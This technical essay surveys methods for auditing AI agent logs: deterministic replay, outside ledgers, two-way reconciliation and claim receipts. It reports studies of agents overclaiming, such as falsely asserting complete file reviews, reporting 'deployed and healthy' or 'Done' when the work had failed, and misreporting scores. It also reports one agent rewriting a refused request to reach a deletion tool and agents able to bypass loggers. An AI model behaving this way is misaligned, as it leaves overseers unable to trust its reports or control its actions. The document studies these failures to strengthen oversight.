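The ticket company might ask whether a rule requiring two approvals would have stopped the deployment. It would have, because the approval log contains only one. The company might also ask about a rule that allows deployments only when customer traffic is low. If nobody recorded the traffic at the time, the company can't tell from the stored state whether that rule would have stopped the deployment, and it can't use today's traffic instead.

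Such answers hold for one decision at a time. If a stricter rule had blocked the deployment at 02:15, the agent would have received a refusal and might have acted differently, so the later entries may not show what would have happened. Zhang and colleagues recorded a run in which their software refused a request because it contained material copied from an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated tool for permanently deleting emails. A company that counts how many of last month's actions a new policy would have blocked may therefore overestimate how much protection the policy provides.

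### Earlier systems that ran the program again

Auditors of ordinary software can do more than recompute consequences, because they can run the audited program itself. PeerReview (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) did this for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Other computers, called witnesses, start a reference copy of the program from a saved state, feed it the logged incoming messages, and compare its outgoing messages with those in the log. If these differ, the computer did not follow the program. The messages are signed, so a witness can prove this to others and can't invent evidence against an honest computer.

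In 2010, Haeberlen, Aditya, Rodrigues and Druschel extended the method to complete virtual machines, so nobody had to adapt the audited software. Their accountable virtual machine logs everything that the software's own execution doesn't determine, such as incoming network data, clock readings and the exact moment each input arrives. The auditor starts a clean copy of the machine, supplies the logged inputs at the same points in its execution, and compares the outputs. They tested it on the online game Counter-Strike, whose players sometimes cheat by modifying the game on their own computers.

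Both systems depend on determinism, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same outputs. Any difference in the outputs is therefore evidence of a fault or a modification. A hosted language model isn't deterministic, so a new answer that differs from the logged one doesn't prove that either occurred.

The harness around the model is ordinary software, however, and can be deterministic if the log includes its clock readings and random numbers. An auditor can treat the model's text as an outside input, as the accountable virtual machine treats a player's keystrokes. By running the harness again with the logged text, the auditor can check whether it passed on the recipient that the model wrote, or skipped a permission check, but not whether the model wrote that text. A Counter-Strike player who fed false mouse movements into the machine from outside would leave a log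 that replays perfectly, and so would someone who replaced a model's answer before the harness logged it. In PeerReview the sender's signature protects incoming messages, but a model's answers usually come without a signature that an outsider could check, so the best available test is to compare them with the provider's own log.

### Choosing a replay mode

NovaFabric's four replay modes cover most of this range. The table compares the descriptions in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper with those in the October report on a later release:

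| Mode | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Runs everything again with the same model, software and data; refuses if these aren't available | Runs nothing; reports whether the run meets the conditions for exact repetition |
| Mocked | Runs the program around the model with stored answers; tools run live | Runs the recorded command with stored model answers and many stored tool results |
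| Semantic | Runs a possibly different model; another model judges whether the answers mean the same | Runs nothing; scores the recorded answers by similarity of their wording |
| Forensic | Runs nothing; steps through the record | The same |

The October report also adds an experimental fifth mode, *intervention*, in which the user replaces a recorded answer to see how the program would have continued.

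Within a month, the descriptions of two modes changed from "runs the model" to "runs nothing", and the semantic mode stopped comparing meaning. So an auditor who reads "verified by exact replay" in a report needs to know the software version as well as the mode.

The forensic mode is the safe choice for an auditor. The mocked mode is closest to an accountable virtual machine, but the September version was not ready for that use. In ten test scenarios, the mocked mode never called a live model, but only two of the ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traced the problem to missing tool results.

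The October version can supply recorded results for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models, and for some others. By default, it ends the replay with an error if the program requests a response that the record doesn't contain, if a tool call doesn't match the recorded one, or if a recorded response remains unused at the end. The last check is easy to forget when writing a replay program, but without it, a replay would appear to succeed even if the harness skipped a permission check and left that check's recorded result unused.

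A "permissive" option turns these errors into warnings, but it also lets calls through model interfaces that the recorder doesn't support go to the real provider, so an auditor should leave it off. Some tool results are also unavailable because the recorder stored only their digests, which is its standard setting for several kinds of tool. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the September tests with the new version, so it is unknown how many of the ten workloads would now complete.

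NovaFabric's way of recording replays is worth copying whatever software the auditor uses. Each replay produces a new record with its own list of differences and a link to the original run. The original stays unchanged, and a second auditor can repeat the replay and compare the two lists.

### What a perfect match is worth

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, report the largest replay result in this literature. Their prototype, OpenKedge, stands between a model and a company's cloud servers. The model might propose shutting down a server because its memory is full. OpenKedge checks the proposal against the company's rules and the stated reason against monitoring data, and acts only if both checks succeed. It then adds an entry to a hash chain:

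$$C_t = \langle i_t,\ J_t,\ E_t,\ a_t,\ H(c_t),\ H(C_{t-1}) \rangle$$

The entry contains the proposal $i_t$, the model's justification $J_t$, the result of the checks $E_t$, the action carried out $a_t$, a digest of the monitoring data and other context $c_t$, and the digest of the previous entry. For simulated cloud operations, He and Yu assembled 7,500 harmless proposals and 2,500 unsafe ones. OpenKedge carried out all the harmless ones, and a script then reconstructed each of their actions from the chain of entries. Every reconstruction matched the recorded action.

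All 7,500 cases had the same outcome, "allowed", so a faulty script that allowed everything would have matched just as well. Replaying the 2,500 refusals too would have tested the rules properly. Each entry also contains the action that the script had to reconstruct, and He and Yu don't describe how the script avoided simply reading it. Their proof treats the context as part of the record, but the formula includes only a digest of the context. Anyone repeating the checks needs the monitoring data from another store, along with the table that translates the model's placeholder names, such as "Node-A7x", into real servers.

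If the script did work from the stored inputs alone, the result shows that those inputs were enough to reproduce the stored actions. This is useful, because many agent logs lack the arguments or policy versions needed to pass such a test. But the result doesn't show that the inputs were true. If a broken sensor had reported full memory on a healthy server, OpenKedge would have approved the shutdown, and the replay would approve it again. Similarly, if the ticket company's harness had logged "0 failed" for a test run with two failures, a replay of policy T-1 would find that the tests had passed.

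A match doesn't show that the log contains every action either. He and Yu prove that replay works in their system under four assumptions, including that every change to the servers goes through OpenKedge and that the recorded context contains everything needed to judge a proposal. The replay can't test these assumptions.

For recomputed decisions, this follows from what the replay compares. If

$$\mathrm{Eval}(A_i, P_i, S_i) = d_i$$

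holds for every entry $i$ in a log, it also holds for every entry that remains after someone deletes some of them. Rebuilding state is a stricter test, because each state depends on the one before, and a missing edit can show up as it did at entry 120. But the missing event must have changed something that somebody later measured. An email that the agent sent without logging it changes no file, and the replay runs on without a difference.

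In some published tests, incomplete records replayed perfectly. Wang's software replayed 96 test cases in four kinds of environment, and every case had a stable digest and was ready for replay. But the receipts that should confirm each stage of an action scored only 51.6% for completeness, partly because Wang deliberately included environments that report events only afterwards. The cases aren't public. In the AGATE study, all 63 rebuilt graphs matched on both harnesses. Zhang and colleagues also listed the stages they expected in 53 of the scenarios, and their records contained 334 of the 376 expected stages on one harness and 328 on the other. Some of the missing stages happened where the software couldn't observe them, and others never happened because a rule stopped the agent first.

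## Finding actions that were never logged or never happened

A hash chain protects an entry only after the harness writes it. The chain and the checkpoint at 06:05 would still have matched if the ticket company's harness had never logged the deployment, or if it had logged "0 failed" without running any tests.

A log can omit an action that happened, or report one that didn't, without any dishonesty. A harness may crash after sending a request but before logging it, or discard a message it can't parse. A model may write that it reran the tests when it didn't, and the harness then records that false statement accurately.

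Financial auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. The international auditing standard ISA 315 calls the first occurrence and the second completeness. Digests and signatures establish neither, so an auditor usually needs records that somebody else wrote. Zhao proves that many claims cannot be established without such records.

### Two histories that leave the same log

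The proofs rest on a simple model of who writes what:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
- An approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account really came from the account's holder.
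- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A *world* is one possible history of the period, together with the records it leaves. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

Let $R(w)$ be the records that the rule reads in world $w$, and let $V$ be the verdict it computes from them. Suppose that the claim holds in $w_1$ and fails in $w_2$, but both worlds leave the same records. Then

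$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2)).$$

The rule must return the same verdict in $w_1$ and $w_2$. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

Zhao illustrates this with an agent that needs permission for every message it sends. In world $w_1$, the agent sends $a$ and $b$, both with permission, and logs both. In world $w_2$, it also sends $c$ without permission and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is $\{a, b\}$ in both worlds. A gateway that recorded every message would have $\{a, b\}$ in $w_1$ and $\{a, b, c\}$ in $w_2$, so an auditor with the gateway's log could tell them apart.

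An agent's own log can never support a claim that all its actions met a policy, because the log would look the same if the agent had committed a violation and left it out. Signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outsider don't solve this, because they cover only the entries that the audited party submitted. The same argument applies to approvals recorded only by the agent's own software.

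This is hard on an honest operator, whose log may be complete. It also means the auditor can't return "supported" for the ticket company's claim "all tests passed", even if the harness log shows a full test run on the deployed commit with no failures. The agent could have run the tests again before deploying and got two failures, and the harness might not have logged that run.

Under this model, one unapproved deployment is also enough to contradict a claim. If a complete approval log contains no approval for a deployment, that deployment broke the policy in every world that fits the records, so finding more records can't change the conclusion.

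The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. Without it, more histories are consistent with the log, so the results about what a log can't support still hold. The result about contradiction then requires outside evidence that the offending action took place, though in practice an operator has little reason to invent an entry that incriminates its own agent.

A sound rule must also be right in every conceivable world, a stricter standard than financial auditors use. They aim for reasonable assurance, test samples, and ignore errors too small to matter, all of which Zhao leaves aside. "Undecidable" therefore covers both a log with obvious gaps and a log from a carefully run system with no sign of trouble. An auditor could sensibly report which of the two applies alongside the verdict.

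### Three log entries and four emails

Zhao applies the rule to an invented company whose agent summarises legal documents and emails them. The company says that a person approves every external email. A checkable version of this claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each of these emails to have a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent.

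Three logs exist. The agent writes one, the authorisation server records the grants, and the mail gateway records every delivery and computes the digest of each attachment itself. Zhao considers five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration: it may email any domain, and an approval step is switched on | March claim undecidable |
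| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree on recipient and attachment; approval at 10:02:11, delivery at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
| C | For email tx-23, a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | This email violated the policy; March claim contradicted |
| D | For email tx-31, no grant or correlation identifier in the agent's log; the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
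| E | A signed and chained agent log with three emails; a gateway log with four; no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for this email |

The configuration in state A contains no record of any email. The matching records for tx-19 account for that one email, but the company would still have to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

For tx-23, the software logged a click on "confirm" in the agent's window under the user's account. But the policy requires a grant, and the authorisation server never issued one. This one email is enough to decide the claim for the whole month. Zhao notes that the finding doesn't rule out that the user intended to send the email.

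If the server's log for the relevant hour hadn't survived, as with tx-31, the same email would have been undecidable.

State E is the one that a check of the agent's log alone would miss entirely. The signature is valid and the chain is intact, but the log lists three emails and the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness didn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it, because the agent shared the account. The mismatch therefore doesn't yet show that the agent did anything wrong. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. Giving the agent its own account would have helped too.

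### Matching in both directions

The auditor found the fourth email by going from the gateway's log to the agent's. Going only the other way would have produced three perfect matches. Reconciliation has to run in both directions because each finds a different fault. If $A$ is the set of actions in the agent's log and $G$ the set in the outside record, for the same kind of action and the same period, then

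- $G \setminus A$, the actions only in the outside record, contains possible omissions from the agent's log
- $A \setminus G$, the actions only in the agent's log, contains possible inventions
- $A \cap G$ contains the pairs whose recipients, amounts or digests the auditor still has to compare, because somebody may have rewritten one side.

Comparing totals isn't enough. Forty log entries and forty deliveries could include one omitted email and one invented one.

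Suppose the ticket company's auditor lists all connections to the deployment server and puts the harness log beside them, with the clock difference already corrected:

| Gateway's clock | Gateway log | Harness log |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15:41 | Connection, 4.1 kB sent | Deployment request |
| 02:22:01 | Connection, 0.3 kB sent | Status query |
| 03:40:12 | Connection, 4.1 kB sent | No entry |
| About 04:05 | No connection | "Rolled back to previous version" |

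The connection at 03:40 is as large as the first deployment request, so the agent may have deployed a second time. But the gateway can't read the traffic, and a long status query might be the same size. If the deployment server's log shows that the agent installed a version at 03:40, and the complete approval log has no approval for it, the claim "deployed after approval" is contradicted. The auditor can't count the claim as supported without the deployment server's log.

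The log records a rollback at 04:05, but the gateway has no matching request. If all traffic from the agent's machine really passes through the gateway, the request never left the machine. Perhaps the connection failed before it reached the gateway and the harness logged the attempt as a success. If so, customers were using the faulty version for longer than the log indicates.

Some mismatches have ordinary explanations. An email the agent sent just before midnight on 31 March may have a delivery time in April, and one log entry can match two deliveries if the mail server retried. The auditor should decide beforehand which actions to match. Nian and colleagues list tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegation to other agents, but few organisations will have an outside record for all six.

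### Whether readers notice a false record

One alternative to a second log is to have an expert or a capable model read the first one closely. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. The name comes from the legal rule that a party can't use its own out-of-court statement to prove that what it said is true.

Five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each worked on fourteen programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated the mechanism of a real production failure with synthetic data, and six came from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 5. Three models then read the harnesses' records, along with the failing test's output from before the run and a list of the final code changes, and tried to identify the fault the agent had worked on.

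In a separate test, the models and a panel of people judged whether a record was genuine. A script had made 115 altered copies of records by removing something from 46, rewriting something in 28 and adding something invented to 41. The models and the panel also got the unaltered versions, because otherwise calling every record suspicious would earn a perfect score.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records | Flagged records with an omission |
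|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | 35% |

The readers diagnosed failures well but were poor at noticing tampering. Gemini's 85% detection rate overstates its ability, because it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. DeepSeek flagged records with omissions about as often as unaltered ones, so its verdict was practically useless for finding missing entries. Every reader found invented entries easier to detect than omissions, presumably because an invented entry is there in the record to examine.

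These alterations were unusually hard to spot. Dai and colleagues kept improving the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers would probably spot cruder alterations more often.

The models also overrated their evidence. They claimed that 87 to 96% of the passages they quoted rested on more than the agent's word, but a mechanical check of each quotation's source found that only 41 to 69% did. Most of those were tool output that the harness itself had saved, and only 16 to 22% of all quotations came from text the harness hadn't written. An auditor who gets a confident, well-referenced report from a model should therefore check who wrote the passages it cites.

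Better records might have helped, but few agent frameworks keep them. Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework hadn't written. None had one, though three had an audit log that partly met this standard. Fourteen either didn't preserve their main session record or could rewrite or delete it in normal operation.

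Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring and had to quote the code for each score. DeepSeek V4 Pro independently found no such record either. People checked only other parts of the survey, where they agreed with the model on 26 of 33 scores, slightly below the 80% target. The survey also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

### What an outside ledger caught

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second log, which they call a ledger. A harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, and the ledger has a recorder at each of these points. One is a proxy that relays all traffic between the harness and the model and keeps a copy. The other records every process started and every file changed. Both write to a hash-chained table outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the table's latest entry.

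Two programs then compare the ledger with the harness's record. One looks for messages in the ledger that are missing from the record, and the other does the reverse. Each record format needs its own short rule for splitting a file into messages, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

Zhao cites an early result from this work, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and inventions, while an outside log flagged all 28. The current version of *Hearsay* still reports both figures. They come from 28 runs in which a modified aider falsified its record while writing it, leaving out a message in 14 runs and adding one in the other 14. The hash chain could not have flagged any of them, because it covers whatever the harness writes. The outside log's result is less impressive than it sounds, because each run contained only one falsehood, all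 the runs used one simple harness, and Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test.

The later tests are better evidence:

| Altered records | Matching rules | Reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged as containing inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 from the original runs | Written with these records in view | 98 | Not comparable: each copy was checked against its original |
| 115 from runs driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mostly written earlier, some exemptions added afterwards | 109 | 1 of 115 |
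| 66 from runs driven by GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Fixed before the first run | 64 | 0 of 84 |
| 56 from GPT-5.5 runs of the other two harnesses | The same fixed rules | 52 | 0 of 56 |

The number of false alarms in the second row depends heavily on the added exemptions. With only the exemptions named in advance, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool result never goes back to the model and so never reaches the proxy. The third row avoids this problem and deserves the most weight. In the last row, the scoring script planned beforehand couldn't read one harness's database export properly, so it would have credited the ledger with detecting 47 alterations instead of 52.

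To check that the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task. The program flagged all 199.

The most useful finding for an auditor is that records can omit tool calls even when nobody has tampered with them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model had sent, with omissions in 19 of the 28 runs. SWE-agent had refused 35 of the missing calls, mostly because the model had sent several at once, and recorded neither the calls nor the refusals. The other two omissions are unexplained. Refused calls have no effect on the world, but an auditor who wants to know what the agent tried to do would be misled by their absence. Of 395 unaltered records, 33 contained a gap or a wrong label that could mislead a reader.

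The ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call, and the ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. As built, it used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

### How a second writer can fail

An agent may be able to bypass the proxy or gateway that records its traffic. In the original *Hearsay* runs, nothing forced the harness to use the proxy, and the harness could have written to the ledger itself. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues prevented both by cutting off all network access except through the proxy and giving each recorder separate database permissions. At the ticket company, the agent could have set up a job on another server to deploy the code at 04:00, and that traffic would never have passed through the gateway for the agent's machine.

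An agent's ordinary actions can bypass a logger. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents that do more than their task requires, describes an observer that intercepts shell commands, such as those for deleting files or downloading data. It misses every file that the agent reads or edits with its built-in tools, because these don't use the shell. The study therefore also records the agent's official event stream and computes digests of all files before and after each run. The event stream is a weak check on the agent's software because that software produces it. The file digests are independent of the software and show that a file changed during a run, but not how many times or which action changed it.

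Observing from the operating system's kernel closes that gap, because the kernel handles every program's access to files and processes. *Agent-Warden* (2026) does this on Linux. It assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent hasn't gained control of it, and it aims to cover only processes and ordinary files within a defined scope. An auditor could use it to find out which program opened the customer file, but would need a record from the company's bank to learn what the bank did with a refund request.

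Two records can also contain the same error. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the harness's own record received it. The proxy then copied the false output into the ledger as it passed to the model. In two of these runs the fault remained, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the harness's record alone. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed the fault in both. Only the recorder on the other side of the harness, which noted the test program's exit code, exposed the false results, and it did so in all 11 runs that contained one. A run's last tool result never returns to the model, so the ledger has only the exit code for it.

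Two recorders can also fail together accidentally, as happened when one run's record contained 4.5 million unusual characters. Both recorders crashed, and Dai and colleagues had to rebuild part of the ledger from files on disk. Two logs in the same database or on the same machine may also be lost together.

Another weakness is that the operator who runs the ledger can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues trusted the operator in most of their tests, but they also asked the model provider for its own copies of 708 calls, and all were identical to the ledger's. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls, so an auditor can't count on getting a copy of every call.

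*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) puts the second writer outside the operator's control. Each service an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the kind of action, its outcome, the time, and digests of the input and output. If the ticket company's payment provider issued such receipts, neither the agent nor the developers could forge one for a refund that never happened.

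A missing receipt is harder to interpret. The agent may not have called the service, or the service may not take part in the scheme. An operator and a service that work together can also suppress or invent receipts. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue them, so for now most second writers will be gateways and servers that the operator's own organisation runs. Their independence depends on which team controls them.

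Keeping a second record also duplicates any private data the agent handled. The *Hearsay* ledger stores every message between harness and model, which for a customer service agent would include customers' names, complaints and account numbers. Figuera's receipts would reveal a good deal about the agent's owner if anyone could read them, so each service encrypts them with a key that lets only the owner recover the text. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and storage time.

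The ticket company could have its gateway decrypt all traffic, which would show whether the connection at 03:40 was a deployment, but this would also put passwords and customer data into another log. Keeping the deployment server's log for a few months is the better choice, because that log records which version was installed and when, and it need not contain any customer's name.

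## What a timeline can verify about long-running work

The ticket company's agent summed up eight hours of work in two sentences. An agent that works for days usually delivers a longer report, in which it often says that it read every file, followed its plan or stayed within budget. Few people watch such a run, so a customer or manager may know nothing about it beyond this report.

### How often closing reports and logs disagree

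Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked for an account of what each had reviewed. They used the tool calls to work out which files had reached the model, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a result. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

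| Final report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Only the reports in the first row contradict the log outright. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports into these groups, while ordinary code measured which files the agents had read. The agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. These rates don't apply to all agent work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour.

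Many agents in the study handed part of the reading to subagents, whose records some harnesses store separately. Smyth and colleagues had to merge these records before measuring anything. An auditor with only the main agent's transcript might accuse the agent of skipping files that a subagent had read.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, so the figure is not a rate of contradictions alone.

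They also studied claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. Most of these claims overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". It had run a health check, but the result showed an older commit. Another agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the intended pull request. An auditor who checked only whether the tests passed and the push succeeded would have accepted the second report. An auditor can find both errors by checking which commit the health check covered and which branch received the push.

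A model can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their list of typical errors and had it check 2,356 claims against the session records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. Readers in the *Hearsay* tests did much worse at noticing altered records, which is a harder task. Yang and colleagues treated the records as genuine, so their method would accept a false report that matches a false log.

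*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the raw model calls and all committed code from two case studies of long projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

### Which records verify which claim

| Claim | Records that would verify it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan came before the results | An outside timestamp on the plan, and a trusted start time for the experiment | Trial runs before the plan |
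| The numbers come from recorded outputs | Raw outputs, and the code that turns them into each number | Errors in the data or the code |
| The report discloses failed attempts | A list of every attempt, from a writer the agent doesn't control | Attempts by a route outside that list |
| The agent kept to its limits | Start and stop times from whoever set the limit; the provider's bill | Spending through another account |
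| Each statement rests on retrieved material | The text as it reached the model, its version, and the statement it supports | Whether the source is right |

Somebody has to arrange most of these records before the work starts. Three projects from 2026 did so for different rows of the table.

### Recomputing the reported numbers

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol choose a research question, carry out the study and write a paper in each of five runs. Its append-only, version-controlled records included its plans, every input it received, every call to another model with the response and cost, and the evidence for each claim in the paper. The agent also had to supply one program that regenerates all reported numbers, tables and figures without calling a model.

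A second agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, copied each first draft with its records, ran the program and compared the output with the paper. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five runs. In one run, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

If the stored data are genuine, such a match rules out numbers that the agent made up while writing. It doesn't rule out a mistake in the analysis, because the reviewer ran the agent's own code, which Fujimura notes is no substitute for an independent implementation. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) had a second program for its four original runs that ignores the stored scores and recomputes every count from the models' raw answers.

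The auditor should also check that the delivered code is the code that produced the results. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, says GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases. But the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. Comparing its digest with theirs would reveal this in seconds.

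Correct numbers can still mislead. In one of Fujimura's runs, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates. In another, a planned control with shuffled data produced changes as large as the supposed effect. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim if this happened, but it didn't apply the rule in the draft's abstract. The reviewer could point this out because the plan was on record. The agent then rewrote its conclusion, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

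### Failed attempts

If an agent tries an analysis ten times and reports the one success, recomputing that result will confirm it without revealing the nine failures. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of automated research systems, warns that reviewers who see only the final paper miss many failures in how a system ran and selected its experiments. It recommends publishing the logs and code with the paper.

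When the agent has logged its failures, comparing the log with the agent's report is enough to find errors and omissions in the report. In another case from *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tests had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four results that had become worse in the delivered version.

Unlogged attempts are harder to find. By Zhao's argument, the agent's own log can never support a claim of completeness such as "These were all the attempts." To check that claim, the auditor needs a list of attempts that the agent didn't write and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as an attempt.

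Under Fujimura's rule, every run counted once its start message had gone out, whatever the result. A separate management agent sent the messages, so the research agent couldn't quietly drop a bad run, though Fujimura, who was in charge, still could. After seeing three results, Fujimura changed the plan to count an earlier pilot run, whose result was also known, and to cancel the last planned run. The paper discloses these changes, and a reader can check them against the registered plan.

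The start messages don't record attempts within a run. Fujimura's experiments ran on a laptop, where no outside service recorded them. But the model was hosted, so its requests to start experiments passed through the provider. The provider's log would be the best place to look for a tenth analysis missing from the agent's records.

### Limits on time and spending

Each of Fujimura's runs had twelve hours for the first draft, not counting pauses when the agent reached its subscription's usage limit. The last run took 18 hours and 1 minute, including 6 hours and 18 minutes of pauses. The remaining 11 hours and 43 minutes were within the twelve hours allowed.

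The result depends on who recorded the pauses. In three runs, after software shortened its conversation history, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from the management agent's records. An auditor who accepts the agent's own list of pauses lets the agent set its own time limit, although this error would not have changed the verdict because the last run had 17 minutes to spare.

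The evidence on spending is weaker. Each run had a $20 budget for calls to another model, and the research agent recorded using about $2 of it. In one run the agent could give only a range, because it couldn't tell how long the provider had kept some cached text. The provider's bill would show the actual amount.

A spending limit is easier to verify if software enforces it before each call. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, describe a program that admits a new call only if

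$$B + R + e \le L$$

where $B$ is the amount already spent, $R$ the amount reserved for calls still running, $e$ the estimated cost of the new call and $L$ the limit. With $14 spent, $3 reserved and a limit of $20, Pollard would refuse a call estimated at $4 and record the refusal. When a call finishes, Pollard replaces the estimate with the actual cost. If calls cost more than estimated, the total can exceed the limit by at most the sum of those differences.

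A recorded refusal is good evidence that the limit was active. But Pollard can't control or record a call that bypasses it, so an auditor should still check its list of calls against the provider's bill.

### Tying each statement to a source

A link in a report doesn't prove that the agent opened the page or that the page supports the sentence beside it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

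Errors can also pass from one agent to another. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) analyses a run in which a subagent reported that a comprehensive search had found a historian whose talks met the user's conditions. The visible record contained no tool calls by that subagent. The main agent adopted the finding and presented further details about the historian as confirmed. An auditor who compared the final report only with the subagent's note would have found that they agreed.

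Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie each claim to a passage and to the run that produced it. Suppose the ticket company's agent tells a customer, "Refunds take 14 days." The receipt for this claim might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Refunds take 14 days.", event 7, characters 31 to 52 of the answer |
| Passage | Refund policy, characters 410 to 440: "We pay refunds within 14 days.", with its digest |
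| Source state | Version of 1 September, which the agent had permission to read |
| Run | Digest of all events up to and including the answer |

The checking program cuts characters 31 to 52 out of the stored answer and compares them with the claim. It does the same for the passage in the stored policy, then recomputes the digest of the events. Finally, it checks a joint digest, which apart from a fixed label at the start is

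$$D = H(E \,\|\, h_c \,\|\, p \,\|\, S \,\|\, M)$$

Here $E$ is the digest of the events, $h_c$ the digest of the claim, $p$ the claim's position, $S$ the digest of the source references, and $M$ a digest that identifies the run's settings and source collection.

Without the joint digest, somebody could attach a genuine citation from one run to a claim from another, and each part would pass its own check. Hu and colleagues tested 1,280 substitutions of this general kind, and the receipts exposed 1,275. Among substitutions that moved a claim, a citation and a separate log together exposed only 18%. Giving both the same run number raised this to 23%, and using the joint receipt raised it to 99%. Checking a receipt during the run took about half a millisecond.

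A valid receipt doesn't establish that the passage supports the claim, so Hu and colleagues check this separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words occur in the passage. For the policy in the example, this rule would also accept "We refuse refunds within 14 days", because five of the six words match. In a test with altered receipts, the program rejected all 144 with structural damage but accepted all 16 with claims written to exploit this rule.

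A stricter rule also looks for contradictions. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, it accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, while the word-matching rule accepted 32%. The stricter rule accepted 9% of unsupported claims on kinds of wording left out of its calibration. A person should still read the passages behind the most important statements.

The design also relies on the harness and logger to record events accurately. After the answer, the program computes the digest of the events, so a harness that stored a false version of the policy would still produce a valid receipt.

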